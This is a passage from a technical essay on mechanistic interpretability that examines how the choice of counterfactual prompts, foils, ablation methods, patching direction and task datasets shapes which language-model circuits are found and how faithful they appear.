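| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Which fact about the landmark to recall |

The Louvre prompt suits the question "Why Rome rather than Paris?", and the country prompt suits "Why Rome rather than Italy?" The Italian prompt suits neither, because it is still about a building in Rome.

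The explanation leaves out whatever the two prompts have in common. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can locate what distinguishes Merkel from Biden, but not what makes the model answer with a country or what detects that the sentence is about a political leader, although the model may need both to produce "Germany".

A negative result needs the same care. According to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, the relevant information was somewhere else if a patch leaves the output unchanged. Its example pairs the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower, so "relevant" can only mean relevant to the difference between the two landmarks. Patching a component that represents the fact that the sentence gives a location would also leave the output unchanged, because the component has the same value in both runs.

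### Altering the names

Heimersheim and Nanda also list ways to alter the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table gives only the names, in order:

| Names in the altered prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice | The names, but not the pattern of repetition | Where the model represents the names |
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name appears twice | The indirect object's name and position |
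| Mary, John, Mary | The order of the names and which one appears twice | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | No name appears twice | Whatever depends on the repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Every name, and none appears twice | All the relevant components |

In the original prompt, the indirect object is Mary, the second name. In "John, Mary, Mary" it is John, the first name, so both its identity and its position change. In "Mary, John, Mary" it is John, the second name, so only its identity changes. Patching from this last prompt would not detect a component that encodes only the indirect object's position, because the component would have the same value as in the original.

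Heimersheim and Nanda say the "Mary, John, Mary" version keeps the subject and indirect object the same. The example in fact swaps them, though it fits what they say it traces. The order "Mary, John, John" would keep Mary as the indirect object but move her to first position, so it would trace position rather than the name.

They recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring a model, because these show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, as Wang and colleagues' three-name reference prompts do. But even with "Alice, Bob, Charlie", the next word should still be a name, so "all the relevant components" means all those relevant to choosing between names.

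A single counterfactual prompt may not reveal every part of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. If the experimenter replaces only "Peace", the head still copies "Nobel", so patching finds the neuron but not the head. Patching finds both if the experimenter replaces only "Nobel" instead.

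### Faithfulness between two prompts

Many researchers now build the second prompt into their measure of faithfulness. Let x be the original prompt and x′ the counterfactual prompt. M is the full model's score, for example its logit difference, and C is the score when everything outside the circuit keeps its value from x′. Wu and colleagues define

faithfulness = ( C(x) − C(x′) ) / ( M(x) − M(x′) )

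This ratio is the circuit's change in score between the two prompts divided by the full model's change. When the input is x′, the components outside the circuit already have their x′ values, so C(x′) equals M(x′). Mueller and colleagues use the same ratio but describe the baseline as the score with every component ablated. The two baselines are the same if ablation replaces each component's value with its value from x′.

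Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the counterfactual, and the circuit's is 2 on the original. The circuit's faithfulness, measured from the counterfactual baseline of −4, is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75%. Without that baseline, it would be 2/4, or 50%. Wang and colleagues calculated their figure of 87% without a baseline, but this probably made little difference, because their reference prompts mention neither of the original names and should favour neither on average.

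We can read the formula as measuring how well a circuit answers the question "Why this output rather than that, given this prompt rather than that?" The score specifies the two outputs, and x and x′ are the two prompts. In Wu and colleagues' example, the prompts are "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and the score compares singular with plural verbs. A perfect circuit would account for the whole shift towards singular verbs when "books" becomes "book".

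A circuit need not account for anything the two prompts have in common. If the logit difference were 10 on the original prompt and 6 on the counterfactual, a circuit could score 100% by explaining only the difference of 4. The other 6 logits would remain unexplained, even though they also favour the model's answer.

The formula fails if the full model has the same score on both prompts, and it becomes unstable if the scores are close. Researchers therefore often discard such pairs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters in words, alters the word, the letter or both, and keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.5. The software by Seth and colleagues warns users who choose an alteration that preserves the answer that it gives no useful signal for attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching.

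That is sensible for a paraphrase, but a pair of prompts with the same answer can still be informative about single components. "John, Mary, John" and "Mary, John, John" both call for "Mary", but the signal about which position to avoid is reversed. Reversing only that signal changes the average logit difference from about 3.3 to −1.3, according to Wang and colleagues' formula for the S-inhibition heads. Patching those heads between the two prompts should therefore make the model prefer "John", although neither prompt does so by itself.

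### When the two contrasts do not match

Researchers choose the foil and the counterfactual prompt separately, so the two may not match. In the toy model, A adds 4 to the logits of both names, B adds 3 to "Mary" and C subtracts 1 from "John". "Mary" then has a logit of 7, and "the" has 6. Suppose we want to know why the model favours "Mary" over "the", and we try three counterfactual prompts.

The first still calls for a name but swaps the roles of Mary and John, so B adds 3 to "John" and C subtracts 1 from "Mary". On the second, A is inactive and "the" wins, but B and C are unchanged. On the third, all three components are inactive. Copying one component at a time from each of these into the original run reduces the lead of "Mary" over "the" by these amounts:

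| Counterfactual prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a name, with the roles swapped | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Calls for "the", with the roles unchanged | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls for "the", with no name to favour | 4 | 3 | 0 |

With the first prompt, A has no effect because it adds 4 to both names in either run. A circuit of only B and C would have a faithfulness of 100%, because it exactly reproduces the change in the full model's score from −3 on the counterfactual prompt to 1 on the original. But this circuit omits A, which contributes most to "Mary" over "the". To find A, we need a counterfactual prompt whose next word should be "the".

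The opposite mismatch is easier to notice. If the foil is "John" and we use the second prompt, the logit difference is 4 in both runs and no patch has any effect.

Mueller and colleagues take the foil from the counterfactual prompt. Their score compares the right answer to the original prompt with the right answer to the altered one, so the contrast between answers matches the contrast between prompts. They warn that the altered prompt then largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, for instance, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than simply producing the indirect object. Their rule also limits the foils to answers that some similar prompt would make correct. Someone asking why the model answers "Mary" rather than "the" has to find a similar prompt that the model completes with "the", which may be harder than changing a name.

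With multiple-choice questions, the counterfactual prompt can easily change what is being explained. Some of Mueller and colleagues' altered prompts relabel the choices from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4. *Query Circuits* (2025) objects that circuits found this way mostly match labels and do little to relate the question to the choices. In effect, they explain why the model answered "D" rather than "4", when most readers would want to know why it answered "D" rather than "A".

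Another option is to reorder the choices so that a different letter becomes correct, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does. This gives a more useful foil but still leaves out part of how the model answers. For example, one question in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark states that a box is brown and then asks for its colour. "Brown" is correct whatever the order, so patching can trace how the model finds the letter next to "brown", but probably not how it selects "brown". For the benchmark's science exam questions, patching could likewise miss how the model uses scientific knowledge.

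### Zeros, averages and noise

Some methods need no second prompt, but they still compare the model's actual values with something. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The replacement values fall into four main types:

| Replacement | What the original value is compared with | Main difficulty |
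|---|---|---|
| Zero | No contribution from the component | Zero has no special meaning in the model |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | No real prompt may produce the average |
| Noise | A run in which random numbers garble the key words | The model never saw such inputs in training |
| Resampled | The component's value on another prompt | The result depends on which prompt |

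Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation, because averages and resampled values keep whatever the chosen prompts share. In the toy model, setting A to zero reveals its 4 logits over "the". Replacing A with its average over prompts that all call for a name reveals nothing, because A is 4 on all of them and the replacement leaves it unchanged.

An average over varied text is a much broader contrast. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same faithfulness ratio but replaces the second prompt with averages over a dataset, so the comparison is roughly with a typical prompt from that dataset. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses averages, despite the objections that they can put a model into unnatural states and remove variation it depends on. It reports that averages gave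 much more complete circuits than activation patching did. We should expect this if the average differs from the original prompt in more ways than a closely matched prompt would.

The choice can make a large difference to the measured error. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searched for the best circuit for the Mary task under each kind of ablation and measured the remaining error. The error was 0.191 with values from a matched counterfactual prompt, 0.264 with averages and 1.779 with resampled values. The lowest error, 0.176, came from constants chosen to harm performance as little as possible. Because each ablation had its own circuit, the differences reflect the circuits as well as the ablations.

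*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well ablating one head at a time identifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with noise and 0.753 with averages. The paper's own method, which accounts for combinations of heads, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four. The type of ablation may therefore matter less when the rest of the experiment suits the question.

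The choice of counterfactual prompt sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the attention heads responsible made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether their outputs were replaced with zeros, averages from 100 ordinary sums or values tailored to each prompt.

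### What Zhang and Nanda found in 2023

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison of these choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They compared adding noise with swapping the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". In both cases they copied values from the original run into the altered one and measured how much of the original answer returned.

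Earlier research using noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers, at the last word of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring several neighbouring layers at once. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, between two and five times as high as the peak with swapped words. For addition and subtraction in another model, GPT-J, however, swapping numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did.

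The output measure also affected where recall seemed to happen. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at the last word-fragment of the subject and divided by the total for the fragments in the middle:

| Alteration | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Someone who used swapped words and probability would conclude that the last fragment matters far more than the middle ones, but with noise and the logit difference they would conclude that it matters slightly less.

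Their results on the Mary sentence are the clearest evidence that different alterations reveal different parts of a circuit. Over 500 prompts, they counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. Using swapped names and the logit difference, they found:

| Alteration | Name movers found | S-inhibition heads found |
|---|---|---|
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
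| The first two names become unrelated names | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

Zhang and Nanda suggest that the first alteration traces which name is the indirect object, or its position, while the second traces where the model handles the names themselves. Another reason the S-inhibition heads would disappear from the results in the second case is that the altered prompt no longer contains "Mary", so restoring a signal to avoid "John" leaves the name movers with no "Mary" to copy.

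The prompt can also limit what a measure can detect. When the second "John" became "Mary", the original answer's probability fell to 3% on average. A patch could then lower it by at most three more percentage points, so measuring probability missed one of the two negative name movers, while measuring the logit difference detected it.

They think noise is less reliable because it disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing information. On the original prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the indirect object. With noise on the second "John", the name movers gave 26% and 21% to the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values fully recovered the logit difference when the names were swapped, but only about half of it under noise.

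Zhang and Nanda also tested sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 45. They describe the heads found with noise and those found with a swapped year as mostly disjoint. But the two sets overlapped more when they measured the logit difference, with each method finding five helpful heads, three of which were the same.

### Two tests from 2026

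In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) tested how much a circuit in ESM-3, a model trained on proteins, depends on the counterfactual. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which ESM-3 treats as tokens. Some chains contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to use the other copy to fill it in.

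To make the counterfactual prompts, they left the copy with the gap unchanged and compared four ways of altering the other copy: replacing every amino acid with a similar one, replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffling the segment, and hiding it completely. For each, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits, and the circuits from the other methods contained most of the same components. Circuits found with one counterfactual also did about equally well when tested with another. Of the individual neurons found with similar replacements, 83.29% were also found with shuffling. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of counterfactual affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed.

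This is good evidence that the details of an alteration need not matter much, but all four alterations removed the match between the two copies and differed mainly in what else they disturbed. Substituting similar amino acids preserves much of the segment's chemistry, which may be why fewer components were needed to account for the difference.

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) varied the contrast much more widely in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. They built circuits without patching, by linking features in different layers that tend to be active on the same prompts and that push the model's internal state in similar directions. They kept the links that occurred more often on prompts showing some behaviour than on a contrast set of other prompts, and used the resulting circuit to reduce the behaviour. They acknowledge that such links only approximate causal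 influence.

They then kept the first set of prompts fixed and changed the contrast set. The overlap is the number of links shared with the original circuit, divided by the number in either circuit:

| Contrast set | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
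| Wikipedia articles | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

For toxic language, using general web text as the comparison gave an almost entirely different set of links. The resulting changes to the model's internal state still pointed in a broadly similar direction and reduced toxicity, though by about 30% less than those from the original set. A circuit can therefore be useful for controlling a behaviour even if its links depend heavily on the comparison.

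For sycophancy (agreement with the user's stated opinion), the unmatched contrast sets eliminated the effect. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions, so comparing them with ordinary prose picks up features specific to multiple-choice questions as well as any related to agreement. Lipton's advice to compare cases with similar histories applies here.

Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference in format, but that can't be the only cause, because most of the effect disappeared even with a new sample of the same kind of prompt, where the overlap was only 0.20. When they instead redivided both sets at random, the average reduction was 0.073, about the same as before.

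## What is allowed to count as an answer?

Once a researcher has chosen a foil and a counterfactual prompt, people can still disagree about what kind of fact would answer the question. For example, the language model Qwen3-14B reads "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is" and continues with "an". With "a" as the foil, at least five kinds of answer are possible:

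| Kind of fact | Why "an" rather than "a"? | Who might want this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | The prompt describes someone who "handles financial records" | A user checking that the output depends on the right words |
| Internal components | Certain attention heads and MLP layers favour "an" | A researcher tracing the computation |
| Learned features | Features for "accountant" are active | Someone who wants to know what the model represents |
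| Training data | The model learned from text containing "an accountant" and similar phrases | Someone choosing what to train a model on |
| Function | "An" can be followed by "accountant" | Someone asking what the behaviour is good for |

All five answers could be true at once, and they compete only if someone assumes that "Why 'an'?" has a single kind of answer. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats attributions to input words, training data and model components as complementary explanations of one output, and argues that researchers study all three with much the same techniques.

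### Features

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested the answer about features. Using attribution graphs, they found features for "accountant" that are active at the word "is", before the model has produced the article. They intervened on such features in Qwen3 models of several sizes, setting them to zero when a model had chosen the right article and multiplying them by five when it had chosen the wrong one.

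When the right article was "an", zeroing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely, but neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". Boosting randomly chosen features did not help in either case.

Swapping the topic and the foil changes the answer, even though the two alternatives stay the same. The features help explain why a model chose "an" rather than "a", but they explain little about the reverse choice. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features matter most when the model has to overcome its general preference for "a", the more common article in English. The two smallest models they tested always chose "a".

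If we say that the model wrote "an" because it was going to write "accountant", the cause comes before the effect, as it does in van Fraassen's tower story. The features for "accountant" are active before the article appears, although the explanation seems to appeal to a later event.

This is the kind of answer to look for if a model might plan something without putting the plan into words, a concern that Hanna and Ameisen give as one reason for their study. A list of attention heads would not show whether the model was planning a particular word. However, only a small share of the total influence in their graphs passed through the planning features. They think that much of the rest passed through features that make both "a" and "an" more likely, which would be irrelevant to the choice between the two.

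### Training data and function

Someone who wants to change how a mechanism develops needs facts about training. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training examples that produce induction heads. If a text contains A followed by B and later contains A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Induction heads are also part of the circuit for the Mary sentence.

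They used an influence function, which estimates how a model would have changed if one training example had counted slightly more. Researchers usually apply this to the model's error on some test text. Chen, Luo and Pan applied it to a score, f, for how strongly a head behaves like an induction head:

influence of z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here L(z) is the model's error on training example z, ∇ measures how a quantity changes with the head's own parameters, and H describes the curvature of the error. The influence is large and positive if learning from z would move the head's parameters in a direction that raises f.

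To test these estimates, they retrained four small Pythia models over the period in which induction heads form. Removing the most influential examples (at most 10% of the total) delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had no such effect. Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters.

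But the models ended up with similar induction scores whether the influential examples had been removed or repeated. The induction heads also continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the period. Citing the influential examples is therefore a good answer to "Why did the heads form by this point in training rather than later?" but a poor one to "Why did the model develop induction heads rather than none?"

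Chen, Luo and Pan give a functional answer to the broader question. They suggest that induction heads reduce the model's error on a wide range of text, so most of the training data pushes the model towards developing them. They also found that slowing the heads' development made the model worse at using earlier text to predict later text, while speeding it up made the model better. A functional answer is useful to someone who wants to know why similar heads appear in many models, even though the models' training texts may have few examples in common.

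### An answer from mathematics

Some answers don't cite an event or a component. *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) discusses a network that has to sort points on a line into two classes. Class A lies between −1/3 and 1/3. Class B has two parts, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1.

A network with one hidden unit, meaning one intermediate number between input and output, cannot do this. The unit's value either always rises or always falls along the line, so A stays between the two parts of B and no single cut-off separates A from B. Two units are enough. If one switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, a point belongs to A exactly when only the first is on.

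If an engineer asks why the one-unit network failed rather than succeeded, the number of units is a complete answer, and it also implies that further training would be useless. Rabiza calls this a non-causal explanation, though he accepts that adding a unit to such a simple network also changes its causal structure. He says that a network with two or more units would classify the points accurately, but "could" is safer because training might not find the right settings. The TransformerLens argument that a one-layer model could not do the Mary task is a similar, informal answer.

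### Necessary or sufficient?

Researchers who agree that an answer should name internal components still have to decide what makes a component relevant. With activation patching, this depends partly on the direction in which they copy values. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two procedures:

- Noising copies a value from the counterfactual run into the original run. If the behaviour breaks, the original value was necessary to maintain it.
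- Denoising copies a value from the original run into the counterfactual run. If the behaviour returns, the original value was sufficient to restore it.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies the same distinction to versions of a model from before and after a stage of training that rewarded correct answers. It adds features to the earlier version to test whether they are sufficient for the improvement in mathematics, and removes features from the later version to test whether they are necessary.

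It is tempting to treat noising and denoising as two ways of checking the same thing, but they can pick out different components. Suppose that components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. All three have the value 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. In an AND gate, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. In an OR gate, C is 1 if at least one of them is. Patching A gives these results:

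| Gate | Patch | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | The behaviour breaks |
| AND | Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing changes |
| OR | Noise A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Nothing changes |
| OR | Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 1 | The behaviour returns |

In the AND gate, noising A breaks the behaviour because C needs both inputs, but denoising A has no effect because B still has its counterfactual value. In the OR gate, noising A has no effect because B is still 1, but denoising A switches C on. The same holds for B by symmetry, and patching C always has an effect. So noising finds all three components of the AND gate but only C in the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

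Whether a component is necessary or sufficient therefore depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the OR gate, A is unnecessary only as long as B keeps its original value. In the AND gate, A would be sufficient if B were already restored.

Denoising can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. In the imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, the counterfactual prompt can replace both "Nobel" and "Peace" with random words. Noising then reveals the role of both words, the head that copies "Nobel", and the neuron that combines the two. Denoising reveals only the neuron, because its restored value already contains the results of everything before it. The three heads that He and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are a similar case.

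### Gates in GPT-2 small

Backup heads behave roughly like OR gates, since the model can work with either the original heads or the backups. Backups usually compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they make up about 70% of a lost component's contribution, which would leave 30% for noising to detect. In the Mary circuit, however, the backups compensate almost fully for the loss of the name movers, so an experimenter who relied on noising the name movers could easily conclude that those heads hardly mattered.

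Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to classify the connections in a circuit. They added an ADDER gate, in which A and B contribute separately to C, so both noising and denoising find A and B. They then searched for circuits in GPT-2 small with each procedure and labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did.

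Their tests on the Mary task fitted these labels. Removing one connection from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one from an OR gate did little damage, and removing two from an ADDER gate did much more than removing one. Most OR gates joined heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same role, while AND gates typically joined heads with different roles. This makes sense if the OR connections are interchangeable and the AND connections perform different parts of the task.

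Most automated searches use noising and favour small circuits. The smallest faithful circuit needs every connection in the AND and ADDER gates, but any one connection from each OR gate is enough. Two searches can therefore return different circuits from the same model, depending on the order they test connections in or on a random starting point. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that combining noising with denoising made the results more consistent and captured more of what the model relies on, but did not noticeably improve faithfulness.

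If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections will be mislabelled as AND connections, so the researchers kept the two circuits about the same size. Even so, the proportions of the three gates depended heavily on the search method, so they reflect the method as well as GPT-2 small.

### Six choices and one circuit

The direction of patching is one of six choices that, according to Miller and colleagues, define an ablation method:

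| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads, neurons or features |
| What is replaced | A component's whole output, a single connection or a whole path |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise or a value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those outside the circuit |
| Direction | Destroy the original signal or restore it |
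| Set of parts | The circuit, or everything outside it |

In 2024 they varied several of these choices for circuits that other researchers had published. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the Mary circuit by replacing the whole outputs of heads with averages and taking account of token positions. Other reasonable combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means the circuit favoured "John".

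Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When the ablation also took token positions into account, the median score was well over 100%, even though this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Replacing activations with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score.

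Even the number of prompts in the average mattered. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% by averaging over about four prompts, and the score rose as they added more. They suspect that averaging over so few prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong names instead of just removing information.

The average score also hid large differences between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Those outliers probably come from prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero, since the score divides by that difference.

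A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays scored 0% when Miller and colleagues replaced everything outside it with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The score was the percentage of correct answers among three sports, so guessing would give 33%. The circuit did worse than that because the replacement values brought in evidence for the wrong sport. The researchers who found the circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every component involved, so this result doesn't refute them.

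Even in a model whose workings are known, what counts as part of a circuit can depend on how researchers test it. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero damages the calculation, but replacing its value with one from another input does not. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, and three automated methods had failed to recover that circuit fully. Those methods used, or approximated, replacement with values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by the same kind of replacement, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

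### What benchmarks have standardised

The MIB benchmark has since fixed many of these choices. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used it. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, which supplies the foil and the values for everything outside the circuit. Each method must produce circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model.

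MIB gives two scores because researchers may want different things from a circuit. The first averages faithfulness over the circuit sizes, and is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the full model. The second measures how far faithfulness is from 100% in either direction, which suits researchers who want to explain what the model does. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, the best entry on the first measure scored 2.43, where matching the full model at every size would give 1. A circuit that outperforms the model by that much is a poor explanation of the model's logit difference.

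The standard makes methods easier to compare, but it also favours methods that use the same relevance relation. On this task, a fast approximation to patching scored 0.03 for distance from the full model (lower is better) when it used counterfactual values to find the circuit, and 0.29 when it used averages. Random circuits scored 0.75. The version that used averages may have found components that matter in comparison with an average, but MIB tests only the comparison with the counterfactual prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later used the same ablations and scores to compare methods.

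### Can almost anything explain almost anything?

Kitcher and Salmon object that on van Fraassen's theory almost anything can explain almost anything. The objection becomes pressing when so many relevance relations are available. Van Fraassen's definition of a why-question places no formal restriction on the relevance relation R. For any two true propositions A and P, R can therefore be a relation that only A bears to P and its contrast class. A is then, by definition, the core of the only direct answer to the question why P is true.

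Their example is the question of why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, with astral influence as the relevance relation R. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then be a relevant answer. They think we should reject the question because modern science doesn't recognise astral influence, but that van Fraassen's theory gives no grounds for rejecting it.

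Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that it does. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context only selects among the scientifically relevant factors. He could therefore reject the question about Kennedy too. In Lloyd and Anderson's example, someone asks how smoking history explains why only one member of a group developed lung cancer. A man who thinks smoking is irrelevant because a tarot reader told him so has no right to reject the question, but he might have that right if he justifiably held a scientific theory on which smoking was irrelevant.

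This restriction answers the charge that the questioner's interests alone determine relevance, although it comes from van Fraassen's discussion and not from his formal definition. Kitcher and Salmon also argue that any adequate restriction would commit him to a view he rejects, that theories have an objective virtue beyond agreeing with what we observe. Lloyd and Anderson think he can avoid this, because scientists can judge which relations are objective only by the theories they accept. Their reply works best where there is a well-established theory. Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory of which parts of a language model matter, so they have to rely more on their experiments.

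Specifying an intervention limits what can count as relevant, much as the missing theory would. Suppose a head counts as relevant only if replacing its output with its value on a stated counterfactual prompt lowers the logit difference by at least 0.1. The experimental result then determines whether the head is relevant, so a researcher can't make it relevant by taking an interest in it. The results on the compiled transformer are encouraging, since three different methods agreed on the circuit once the intervention was fixed.

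But researchers still choose the intervention, and they could keep changing it until a favoured circuit scored well. Choosing it in advance, or stating exactly which causal quantity the experiment is meant to estimate, would make this harder. An answer can also pass the test without being informative. Copying the whole residual stream at the last token, just before the model computes its logits, always restores the original answer, but it explains almost nothing about why the model chose "Mary".

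## How does a curated dataset narrow what a circuit explains?

Someone who has settled the foil, the counterfactual prompt and the kind of answer still has to say which prompts the question is about. Circuit researchers do this by building a task dataset, the set of prompts on which they find and test the circuit. A task's name, such as "indirect object identification", suggests that the topic is an ability. But the experiment measures an average. If D is the dataset and d(x) is the logit difference on prompt x, the topic is roughly that

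(1/|D|) Σ_x d(x) > 0

where the sum runs over the prompts in D. A different D gives a different proposition to explain, even if the task keeps its name.

Researchers usually build a circuit from the components or connections with the largest average effects, and then compare the circuit's average score with the model's. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt, which comes entirely from head A on half the prompts and entirely from head B on the other half. Each head has an average effect of 2, so the circuit includes both, and a reader could easily mistake them for two parts of one mechanism. If only one prompt in twenty used B, its average effect would be 0.2. A circuit without B would still have a faithfulness of 95%, but it would not explain the model's output on the prompts that use B.

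### What the prompts leave out

Datasets for the same task can differ considerably. Wang and colleagues drew their places and objects from a list of 20 common words. A later version of the dataset has only eight objects: a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack. Another study of the task used a different set of eight objects, including "the keys", with 29 names and four sentence patterns. A large number of prompts does not make up for limited variety, because 100,000 prompts from 15 templates still contain only 15 kinds of sentence.

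Almost all these datasets also require single-token answers, which excludes every name that the model's vocabulary splits into fragments. These are probably the rarer names. Makou and colleagues restricted their words much further for a study of word frequency. They began with 26,863 tokens that are whole words in unaccented Latin letters, then kept only lowercase words and matched the lengths across frequency bands, which left 703 words in each of the four main bands. These restrictions were sensible because rare words also tend to be longer and more often capitalised, but they accept that their conclusions apply to controlled differences in frequency, not to everything that makes rare words unusual.

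### Dropping the failures

Researchers often drop the prompts that the model gets wrong. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, for example, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit only when the model predicted the correct indirect object. This is reasonable because the question "Why did the model prefer 'Mary'?" has a false presupposition on any prompt where the model preferred "John".

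Filtering for correct answers makes the topic true by selection. A model that chose between the two names at random would be right about half the time, but it would be right on every prompt left after filtering, so its perfect score would not be evidence of an ability. A circuit found on filtered prompts can explain how the model gets the right answer when it does, but not why it succeeds on these prompts and fails on others. By Lipton's Difference Condition, that explanation has to cite something the failures lack, so researchers need to keep some failures for comparison. Zhang and colleagues had to keep GPT-2 small's mistakes to discover that the circuit for the Mary task reproduces few of them.

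### 79.7% or 99.3%?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, made the failures their subject. They gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the Mary type, and it failed on 61 of them, for an accuracy of 79.7%. This looks much worse than the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found, but the two scores have different contrast classes:

| Study | What counts as a success | Result |
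|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The right name has a higher logit than the subject's name | 99.3% |
| Mueller and colleagues | The right name is the most probable token | 92% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | The right name is the first word the model writes | 79.7% |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model write three tokens, always taking the most probable, and compared the first word with the right name. Suppose the right name is "Mary" and a model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 35% and "John" 1%. This is a clear success by Wang and colleagues' score but a failure by Moghadasi and Ghaderi's. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the figures are not comparable.

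Their criterion is close to Mueller and colleagues', so the gap between 79.7% and 92% must come mostly from the prompts. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody gives "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255, an accuracy of 92.5%. The effect persisted when they regenerated the prompts with other random seeds. Across five sets, the model failed on 75.0% to 93.3% of the prompts with keys, and its overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% (the headline figure) to 85.7%.

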